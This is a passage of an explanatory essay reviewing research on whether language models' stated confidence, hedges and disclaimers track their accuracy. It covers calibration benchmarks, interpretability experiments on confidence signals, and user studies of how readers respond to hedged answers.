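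A model could score well here without identifying which of its answers are wrong. Suppose it gets 90 per cent of the first three kinds of question right and states 90 per cent confidence in each of those answers, then guesses on the unknowable questions and states 25 per cent. Its Brier score would be 0.114, close to the best, although its confidence would depend only on the kind of question. Those confidence figures would still be useful to someone asking about a kiosk in Madrid, but they wouldn't help anyone find the mistakes in a page of calculations.

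The volunteer clearly knew more than their score of 0.105 reflects. They would have scored about 0.157 if they had stated their actual accuracy on each kind of question (88, 92, 56 and 28 per cent) as their confidence. These four figures average 66 per cent, but the paper gives overall accuracy as 70.5 per cent, so one of the numbers must be wrong, though the difference is too small to change the conclusion. One volunteer also can't represent people in general.

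Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, it had a calibration error of 46 points at 34 per cent accuracy. Most of that error must be overconfidence, because a model with such low accuracy has little room to understate it. The model can therefore be overconfident or underconfident, depending on the question.

### Ordinary trivia

Meyer and colleagues compared stated confidence with other signals in September 2026. They gave 100 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, and discarded one question whose answer is disputed. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer. In a separate call, the researchers asked the model how likely that answer was to be true, a worded version of P(True). They also had it answer the question three more times to measure agreement.

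| Signal | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 2.9 points | 0.956 | 4.8 points | 0.937 |
| Confidence from a separate call | 13.3 points | 0.920 | 7.5 points | 0.959 |
| Agreement among three more answers | 6.4 points | 0.765 | 14.4 points | 0.790 |

Stated confidence was well calibrated and good at separating right answers from wrong ones. If this held generally, users could find most errors by checking the few answers with the lowest confidence. But DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so one more error stated with full confidence could lower the AUROC by about a tenth. The models were also right more than 90 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't conflict with the large errors on Humanity's Last Exam.

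Agreement did worst because models often repeat their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. A model that has learned a misconception will usually repeat it when asked again. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, though, because three extra answers allow only four possible scores, which creates many ties. The researchers also matched normalised wording, whereas semantic entropy compares meanings. More samples would give a finer measure but wouldn't expose an error that the model makes every time.

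In longer text, confidence differed less between true and false claims. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Its confidence averaged 92 per cent for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83 per cent for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. Five claims are too few for a precise estimate, but a reader who saw 83 per cent beside a statement would probably accept it.

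### Changing the question about confidence

Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the prompt, even when the answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues kept each trivia answer fixed and asked for a confidence in two more ways. One prompt paraphrased the question, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 100 per cent. Confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. It crossed 80 per cent for between 4 and 9 per cent of answers, so an assistant that displayed a warning below that threshold would have flagged different answers depending on the wording. Neither wording was reliably better. The paraphrase improved DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but reduced Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927.

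Han and colleagues found a larger effect when they asked o3 to explain its confidence as well as its answers to the simple maths problems. Its calibration error fell from 24 to 9 points, and its accuracy didn't change. The added instruction removed most of its low confidence scores, even though o3 gave no explanation. The instruction didn't affect the other three models.

The format of the answer can create problems unrelated to the model's judgment. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, Mistral 7B sometimes gave no usable number when asked for its confidence. With one wording of the task, their program could extract a number from only 0.2 per cent of replies on a test of whether film reviews are positive. An average over those replies would describe a tiny and possibly unusual sample. In ConfidenceBench, some OpenAI and Google models refused to supply words from copyrighted books, and the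 researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25 per cent confidence, so those scores reflect copyright policy more than the models' doubt.

A scoring program can also make a model look overconfident by marking right answers wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee's default program read only the first character of each reply. When they asked the models to reason before choosing an option on a science test, replies began with words such as "Let" or "The", and average measured accuracy fell from 80 to 14 per cent. A program that looked for the final answer in the same replies measured 76 per cent.

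Using token probabilities to measure confidence avoids having to word a question about it, but researchers must still choose how to calculate it. They can use the raw probability of the chosen letter, or divide it by the total probability of all the valid letters. If a model gives "B" a probability of 0.08 and the other three letters 0.02 in total, with the rest going to words such as "The", its confidence in B is 8 per cent by the first method and 80 per cent by the second. Across 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, switching between the methods changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 15 points. In the most extreme case, the ECE went from 89 points to 7, even though the model and its answers were the same.

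## What inside the model produces its stated confidence?

A model that states 90 per cent confidence in the answer "1931" may have assessed that answer, or it may be writing a number that often follows such a request. Better training or an outside tool might reveal an assessment if the model contains one, but rewording the request won't help if it doesn't. Because the reply looks the same in both cases, researchers examine the model's internal activity while it runs to find out which is true.

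### Probing, steering and patching

A model keeps a list of thousands of numbers for every token it processes and updates the list layer by layer. These lists are the model's internal activity. The list for a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a property such as confidence may correspond to a direction in that space.

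Researchers mainly use three methods:

- **Probing** means training a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the numbers, to predict something from the internal activity, such as whether an answer is right. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.
- **Steering** means pushing the activity in a chosen direction while the model runs. If the model then states higher confidence, that direction affects what it states.
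- **Patching** means copying activity from one run of the model into another at a particular token and layer. If the second run's confidence moves towards the first run's, the copied activity carries information that affects confidence.

Steering and patching can reveal causes, which probing can't, but they may put the model in states that ordinary text would never produce.

### An accuracy signal at right angles to stated confidence

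*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* looks for two separate signals in open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To measure accuracy, the researchers had each model attempt every question 50 times. They trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it answered. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe accounted for up to 55 per cent of the variation in accuracy on new questions, although the prompt never mentioned confidence.

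A second probe used a prompt that asked the model how confident it was that it could solve a problem and told it not to try. This probe accounted for up to 85 per cent of the variation in stated confidence.

The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Moving the model's activity one unit along the confidence direction would therefore change the accuracy reading by less than 0.04 units, so the model's stated confidence could rise a lot with almost no change in its internal estimate of accuracy.

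A right angle between the two directions doesn't prove that their readings are unrelated. On a chart of people's height and weight, the axes are at right angles, yet taller people still tend to be heavier. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly always close to a right angle. The researchers repeated the comparison with ten directions for each signal and again found angles close to those between random sets, but sets of directions at right angles can also have related readings.

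The steering experiments provide stronger evidence that the confidence direction affects the model's stated confidence. To find a direction for steering, the researchers added notes to each question telling the model how confident to be, then compared its activity when it stated high and low confidence. On maths problems, Mistral 7B stated an average confidence of 65 per cent without steering, 23 per cent when steered strongly downwards and 99 per cent when steered strongly upwards. Directions found in the pretrained models also changed stated confidence in their post-trained versions. But the directions may partly represent following the instructions in the notes.

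The researchers then combined the two signals. For each maths problem, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success and steered the model by the amount that would normally make it state that number. The ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These figures use the average of 50 ratings per problem, so a single rating would probably be less accurate. Most of the improvement also comes from the probe, which is an outside tool, and an assistant could display the probe's estimate directly instead of steering the model to write it.

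In the researchers' view, the models are overconfident because they fail to express information they already have.

### An assessment stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied a model's confidence in an answer it had already given. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, and general-knowledge questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by an instruction to choose one of ten confidence grades, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon.

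The model might assess its answer only at the colon, after the prompt has asked for a grade. Or it might assess the answer by the line break, before the request, and store the result there to retrieve later. A token can't draw on later text, so an assessment stored at the line break can't be a response to the request.

Several experiments support storage and retrieval:

- **Steering** at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, it had no effect.
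- **Patching** partly restored confidence that the researchers had removed. When they replaced the activity for the answer with an average from other questions, confidence fell to the lowest grade. Restoring the original activity at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24 per cent of the loss, while doing the same at the next token recovered nothing.
- **Swapping** activity at the line break between questions moved confidence towards the level of the question it came from. The line break must therefore carry more than the content of the answer, which would not transfer in this way.

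The researchers also blocked particular tokens from drawing on others. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon from the line break changed the model's digit about 21 per cent of the time. Blocking the colon from the question and answer changed the digit only about 10 per cent of the time, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token did.

With the longer prompt, blocking the direct route from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information also travels through the hundred or so tokens of instructions between them. Preventing all later tokens from attending to the last token of the answer changed the grade 50 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent when the line break was blocked in the same way. The line break is therefore an important store of the information, but not the only one.

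Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the model automatically assesses its answer while producing it. Their evidence is slightly weaker than this conclusion, because the model was reading an answer they had pasted in. They also told it at the start of the prompt that it would see an answer it had given before, which may have hinted that the answer would be reviewed. The experiments do show that the model assesses the answer before it is asked for a grade.

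The stored assessment was also more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, and activity at the line break explained a further 38 per cent. Gemma's stated confidence made little use of the token probabilities, even though they separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

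The main results held for Qwen 2.5 7B and mostly for Magistral Small, which reasons at length before answering. In Magistral, replacing the activity at the line break with an average did not change its confidence, apparently because its written reasoning contained the same information.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Timing explains much of the apparent conflict between the finding that stated confidence is nearly unrelated to accuracy inside a model and the finding that it comes from a real assessment of the answer. In the experiments with Llama, Qwen and Mistral, the models stated their confidence before attempting the problem, so there was no answer to assess. Gemma stated its confidence afterwards. The models also differed in size, and the main tests used different kinds of questions.

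A stored assessment can determine the stated confidence and still be a poor guide to accuracy. If the assessment mostly reflects how familiar an answer seems, the model could store it after the answer and retrieve it faithfully, but still be overconfident about popular misconceptions. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 shows that its assessment contained some information about correctness, but is also consistent with many such mistakes.

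The two papers suggest different remedies. If the model has an accurate signal but fails to express it, the way it expresses that signal needs repair. If it accurately reports a poor assessment, the assessment has to improve. Pushing Gemma's activity along the accuracy direction at the line break would help show which is true. If its stated confidence didn't change, the problem would mainly be in how the model expresses the signal.

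One result suggests that asking for an answer and a confidence together worsens the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* also compared average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence problems, and did the same for accuracy. When Qwen only had to state its confidence, the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. The similarity fell as low as −0.63 when Qwen also had to solve the problem in the same reply, so activity associated with high confidence pointed away from activity associated with success.

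The researchers call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is doubtful. The joint prompt asked for the number first, and they measured the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may be enough to cause the change.

### Why rescaling repairs calibration but not discrimination

An overlapping team at Google DeepMind compared stated and token-probability confidence in four models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The team turned obscure factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and calculated token-probability confidence from the model's choice. They then showed the model its answer in a separate prompt and asked it to choose one of the same ten confidence grades.

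They report an ECE of 16 to 27 points for stated confidence and 3 to 11 points for token-probability confidence, but only the second set of figures comes after rescaling. The full results are less flattering to token probabilities:

| Model | ECE of stated confidence, before → after rescaling | ECE of token probabilities, before → after rescaling | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probabilities |
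|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.1 → 1.8 | 38.8 → 3.3 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 26.6 → 0.1 | 25.7 → 3.7 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 15.9 → 3.2 | 24.2 → 10.7 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 18.7 → 0.5 | 29.0 → 7.9 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in three of the four models before rescaling, and had lower error in all four after rescaling. The main advantage of token probabilities is in the last two columns.

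To rescale token probabilities, the researchers divided the model's raw score z for each option by a constant τ before turning the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ)

They chose τ to minimise the ECE on a separate set of 1,000 questions, and for GPT-4o it was 4.1. Suppose the model gives one option 99 per cent and divides the rest equally among the other three. Rescaling lowers the 99 per cent to 57. It would lower 90 per cent to 43, so the first answer still ranks above the second.

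For stated confidence, the researchers replaced each grade with a value based on how often answers with that grade had been right on the separate questions. They never gave a higher grade a lower value than the grades below it. If "Almost certain" answers were right 65 per cent of the time, for instance, that grade would become 65 per cent.

AUROC depends only on the order of the answers. Changing the values without changing the order therefore leaves it the same, and no rescaling can separate a right and a wrong answer that received the same grade. (With four options, rescaling token probabilities can reorder a few answers, because the result also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability.)

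After rescaling, GPT-4o's stated confidence had a near-perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.1 points, but its AUROC was still 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A developer can correct average overconfidence by using a table to replace each stated confidence with an adjusted one, but distinguishing right answers from wrong ones more reliably requires more information about each answer.

### Confidence that affects behavior

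Kumaran, Daw and colleagues next let the models decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 57 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69 per cent, compared with 64 per cent when it had to answer everything. In all four models, stated confidence and token-probability confidence each helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the other measure and for question difficulty. Stated confidence helped predict these decisions even though it was barely better than chance at identifying the models' errors.

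The researchers tested for a causal link in Gemma by steering. The model declined 28 per cent of the questions without steering, 66.5 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence. But they built the steering direction by comparing two groups of questions, those where the model strongly preferred its best answer over declining and those where it didn't, so some effect on declining was built into the method.

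The models also followed explicit thresholds only loosely. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. When its confidence, measured by rescaled token probabilities, was 80 per cent, it should have answered at any threshold below 80, but it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46.

A probe of Gemma's activity just before it answered predicted both kinds of confidence, and it captured information that neither contained alone. But a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, so the researchers found no accurate internal signal of correctness that Gemma was failing to report in this test.

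This weakens the general claim that models know when they are wrong and don't say so. The probe that predicted accuracy in Qwen 2.5 7B had an easier task if the questions varied more in difficulty, because recognising a hard problem is enough to predict many failures. Such a signal also need not be self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* found that a classifier that uses one model's activity can often predict another model's correctness about as well as one that uses that other model's own activity.

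### Tracing the number to training data

Stated confidence could also come partly from training text in which people or chatbots say how confident they are. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested this in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They applied a method called TracVC to open models whose training data is at least partly public, including three OLMo assistants.

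The method has three steps:

1. The model answers a question and, when asked, states the probability that the answer is right.
2. A text search finds ten training documents that resemble the question and answer, and ten that resemble the request for a probability and the model's reply. The researchers search pretraining and post-training data separately.
3. A program scores each document by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient of the whole exchange.

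The researchers then compare every document about the content with every document about confidence. Their content-over-confidence ratio is the number of comparisons in which the content document scores higher, divided by the number in which the confidence document does. A ratio of 1 means that the two kinds score higher equally often.

The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B, which means the content document won about 44, 59 and 54 per cent of the comparisons, respectively. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty without basing them on relevant content. They also conclude that larger models are no better grounded in content than smaller ones, but this comparison included only one 13-billion-parameter model.

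Even for OLMo2-13B, the result depends on how influence is summarized. In more than half of cases, the single most influential document was a pretraining text about confidence, but the content documents had higher average influence scores.

The exchange includes the question and answer as well as the stated probability. When the researchers left the probability out, the ratios hardly changed, falling from 0.78 to 0.75 and from 1.42 to 1.41. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also suggests a more basic problem, that the scores reveal little about why the model stated one probability instead of another.

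The gradients are computed only for the table that gives each token its starting numbers. A text's gradient there is zero for any token it doesn't contain, so only tokens that a document shares with the exchange can add to the score. The text search in the second step also relies on shared words. A document may therefore score highly because it contains words such as "confidence" and "probability", whether or not training on it led the model to state a high number.

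Similar gradients also don't show that the model would have stated a different confidence if it hadn't been trained on the document. The researchers did not retrain a model to check, and two of them found in separate work that different kinds of attribution method hardly agree. TracVC raises the possibility that models learn to sound confident from unrelated text, but it can't establish that they do.

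### Circuits for known and unknown names

Researchers have found a more specific mechanism that helps determine whether a model answers at all. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined open models from Google's Gemma 2 family and found that some directions respond to names the model can recall facts about, such as those of well-known films, cities or athletes, while others respond to unfamiliar names. Steering the assistant along the "unknown" direction made it decline questions about famous names, and steering it along the "known" direction made it invent facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

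Directions found in the pretrained model also affected whether the post-trained assistant declined to answer. Post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

The Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers found a similar circuit. By default, the model tends to decline to answer. When a name is familiar, other parts of the network suppress this response. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines the same question about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the parts that signal a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

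The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. It apparently recognised his name strongly enough to suppress the default response, but couldn't recall any of his papers. The same thing could happen with a famous bridge whose opening date the model never learned. If the model's caveats depended only on how familiar the bridge was, it would guess the date without warning the user.

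### What a model can report about its internal activity

A signal can control whether a model answers even if the model can't describe the signal, so a model can contain information that it can't report. To test whether a model can report on its internal activity, researchers need to know what that activity represents. Lindsey ensured this by inserting activity whose meaning was already known.

His concept-injection test, which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20 per cent of the time at the best settings, is a form of steering. To obtain a pattern for capital letters, for example, he recorded a model's activity on text written in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text. When he added this pattern to Claude Opus 4.1's activity, the model reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection at the start of its reply, before the pattern could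 have influenced enough text for the model to infer the concept from its own words.

The injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model, and other models succeeded less often. Even a successful report may contain invented details. For instance, Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", and nobody can check whether that describes anything inside the model.

Lindsey's test with the word "bread" is closer to the way a model might assess its own answer. He inserted the word into a reply as if Opus 4.1 had written it, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. It evidently used its earlier activity to judge what it had written, somewhat as Gemma retrieves an assessment from the line break.

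The 20 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a model can report its own uncertainty. An injected concept is artificial and may be much stronger than ordinary doubt about a date. On the other hand, a model may have a relevant signal every time it answers, whereas it has probably never encountered an injected concept in training.

A model that fails to report a signal may still be able to report it. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in these tests, and versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did better.

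## Do caveats in an answer tell readers which answers are wrong?

Assistants rarely give a confidence figure unless asked. Doubt usually appears in words, either as a hedge on a particular claim ("I think it opened in 1931") or as a disclaimer that comes with every answer ("I can make mistakes"). A hedge can help readers find errors only if the model hedges more when it is less sure and readers treat hedged claims differently from plain ones.

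### Measuring whether hedges are faithful

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured how well a model's wording matches its own uncertainty. They split an answer into separate claims and give each claim two numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Decisiveness** is the probability a reader would give the claim, judging only by the wording. A language model estimates this, and its estimates for common phrases largely agree with a survey of how people interpret them.
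- **Intrinsic confidence** is how consistently the model repeats the claim. The researchers ask the same question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that don't contradict it.

The score for the whole answer is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes, "The bridge is steel. It opened in 1931." All 20 new answers agree about the steel, but eight give another year, so the model's confidence is 1 for the first claim and 0.6 for the second. It stated both claims without hedging, so its decisiveness is 1 for each. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the faithfulness is 0.8. If the model had written "I think it opened in 1931", and readers took that to mean 70 per cent sure, the second gap would be 0.1 and the faithfulness 0.95.

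Yona and colleagues compare models by averaging their scores within each of ten confidence bands and then across the bands. A simple average would give a high score to a model that was sure of nearly everything, even if it never hedged. With the banded average, a model that states every claim flatly gets about 0.5.

Without special instructions, all five models in the study, from the GPT and Gemini families of the time, never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the models were told to hedge if unsure, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one set of questions, and GPT-4 reached 0.63 when also given examples. Every other score stayed below 0.6.

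*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without instructions to express uncertainty, average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and the models often sounded certain even when their answers varied a lot. With the best of several simple prompts for each set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

The researchers then had a language model write more elaborate instructions that describe the assistant as highly aware of its own certainty and give examples of hedging phrases. On questions about obscure facts, these instructions raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Instructions that encouraged hedging but left out the description of self-awareness produced most of this gain in three of the four models tested and about half in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Human judges preferred answers written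 under the full instructions 83 per cent of the time over answers written under a simple request for hedges.

### What a faithful hedge leaves out

A model can do well on these scores with hedges that are as useless as a general caveat for sorting right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it words every claim so that it sounds 50 per cent likely. Averaged over all levels of confidence, the gap between 0.5 and the model's confidence is 0.25, so the model scores 0.75, which equals the best result Liu, Yona and colleagues report for obscure facts.

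A higher score can therefore come from hedging more, without hedging in the right places. Yona and colleagues found signs of this. The best-scoring models had begun to hedge some answers, but their decisiveness was only weakly correlated with their confidence. They sometimes hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones flatly. A correlation between decisiveness and confidence is better evidence than a high score that hedges can guide a reader.

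Faithfulness also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that flatly states the same wrong year 20 times gets a perfect score. Meyer and colleagues' trivia test suggests this is a real problem, because models often repeated their mistakes when asked again. Liu, Yona and colleagues found that faithfulness was only weakly or moderately related to calibration in most models. One prompting method designed to improve calibration, in which the model lists facts and reflects on them before answering, reduced faithfulness to between 0.17 and 0.29.

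I think faithful hedging is still useful, because readers would at least learn when the model's answer was unstable. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same measure for models trained to hedge.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Standing disclaimers were once fairly common in chatbots' answers about health. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions collected from online searches, asking each question three times (*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, 2025). They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model explicitly said that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so suggesting a visit to a doctor didn't count.

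| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The direction is clear, but the individual figures depend heavily on which models the researchers included. They included only one model for 2022, and rates for 2024 ranged from 2.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 57.2 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

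For mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their own results, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from that year, gave disclaimers for 26 to 69 per cent of images, depending on the type. A simple average across the four models would be about 10 per cent.

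Sharma and colleagues think the decline in disclaimers endangers patients, who may mistake a fluent answer for a clinician's. How much patients have lost depends on how informative the disclaimers were. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 81 per cent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 per cent of those about drug safety and interactions, where an error can also do serious harm. It seems to have been responding more to how sensitive the topic was than to how doubtful the answer was.

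Disclaimers on images were somewhat more informative. GPT-4 Turbo gave one for 34 per cent of mammograms overall and 52 per cent of the most suspicious ones, but its reading of a suspicious mammogram isn't necessarily less reliable. Models that read images more accurately also tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), so a disclaimer was a rough sign of a weaker model, but it didn't show that a particular answer was wrong.

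The decline in warnings mostly removed unneeded text for readers who already know that a chatbot is not a doctor. Other readers lost a useful warning, although a single notice could give them the same information as well as a sentence in every answer. The researchers used the models through programming interfaces, so their figures exclude any warning an app displays beside the conversation.

The study can't show whether models now disclose less of their uncertainty, because it didn't count hedges on particular claims. If a model replaced "I am not a doctor" with "this rash could also be shingles", its answers would be more informative, but its disclaimer rate would fall. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimers would probably help patients more than putting one on every answer.

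### What readers can tell from a plain answer

Without a caveat, readers have to judge an answer by how it sounds, and they do this badly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 301 people in total. In the first, 122 participants read models' answers with ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

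| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the exam questions, readers were also much too confident that the answers were right. However, the researchers had chosen questions that covered all levels of model confidence about evenly, and the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Trusting most answers would be less of a mistake in everyday use, where models are right more often.

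In the second experiment, 179 other participants saw explanations rewritten to vary in tone and length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The barest versions gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the barest ones.

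*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* similarly found, in an experiment with 308 people, that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Asking an assistant to explain itself may therefore make its mistakes more convincing.

### How readers respond to hedges

Readers notice hedges. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, readers were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure".

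Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases:

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The listed figures are all multiples of 4 per cent, so each phrase was probably judged only about 25 times, and the order of the middle three is uncertain. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to chance.

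Steyvers and colleagues also estimated how well readers would judge answers if hedges followed the model's confidence. They had varied the tone of each explanation independently of that confidence, so for this analysis they kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when an explanation said "I am not sure" about an answer with low token-probability confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

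This is a simulation, because no participant saw a whole series of well-matched hedges. People who saw such a series might learn to rely on the hedges more, or might stop noticing them.

On the exam questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's. Matching the tone to the model's confidence helped them judge its answers but didn't make their own more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialised knowledge the questions required, so those who correctly doubted an answer often had no better one to offer. Across all these experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

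### When random hedges help

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that hedges can improve readers' answers. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and gave most participants help from a fictional AI search engine. The engine was wrong on half of the questions. For some participants, it also hedged half of its answers, which the researchers chose at random.

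Participants who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") had less confidence in the engine, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly than those who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement was attributed to less reliance on wrong answers, although participants still accepted some of them. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

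The hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong, and disagreeing at random with an engine that is right half the time wouldn't raise accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The participants must therefore have found another way to tell good answers from bad. They could follow the engine's links and use any other resource, and the hedges may have prompted them to check the answers.

If so, the benefit depended on the engine's very high error rate. If an engine were wrong 5 per cent of the time and hedged at random, readers who checked the hedged answers would check 19 right ones for every wrong one.

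### Disclaimers and highlighted words

A standing disclaimer could work the same way, by reminding readers to think. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested this with 400 people in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had selected the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

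A control group saw plain advice, and the others saw one of three variations:

- a fixed reminder to verify the information
- red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an argument that led to the answer without stating it.

On the logic questions, the researchers looked at cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. They calculated how often participants switched to correct advice and how often they resisted wrong advice. The rate of switching to correct advice divided by the rate of switching to wrong advice is 1 if people follow both equally often.

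| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly. Highlighting made people resist more wrong advice. They also seemed to follow less of the right advice, but that drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the variations improved the ratio for the jars.

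A general caveat can't identify wrong answers, so any improvement must have come from the readers' own thinking. This would explain why the disclaimer helped on the logic task, where readers could find the flaw by working through the argument, but not on the bean-counting task, where some beans were hidden behind others. It also fits the other experiments, since Kim and colleagues' participants could consult sources, while most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants had neither sources nor expertise.

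I would treat the disclaimer's success cautiously, though. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons between this ratio and the control group's, using three definitions of reliance for the jars. Only the disclaimer's result on the logic questions was significant (p = 0.04), and one such result in 12 could easily be chance. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, while regular users of an assistant may see it thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that appears constantly.

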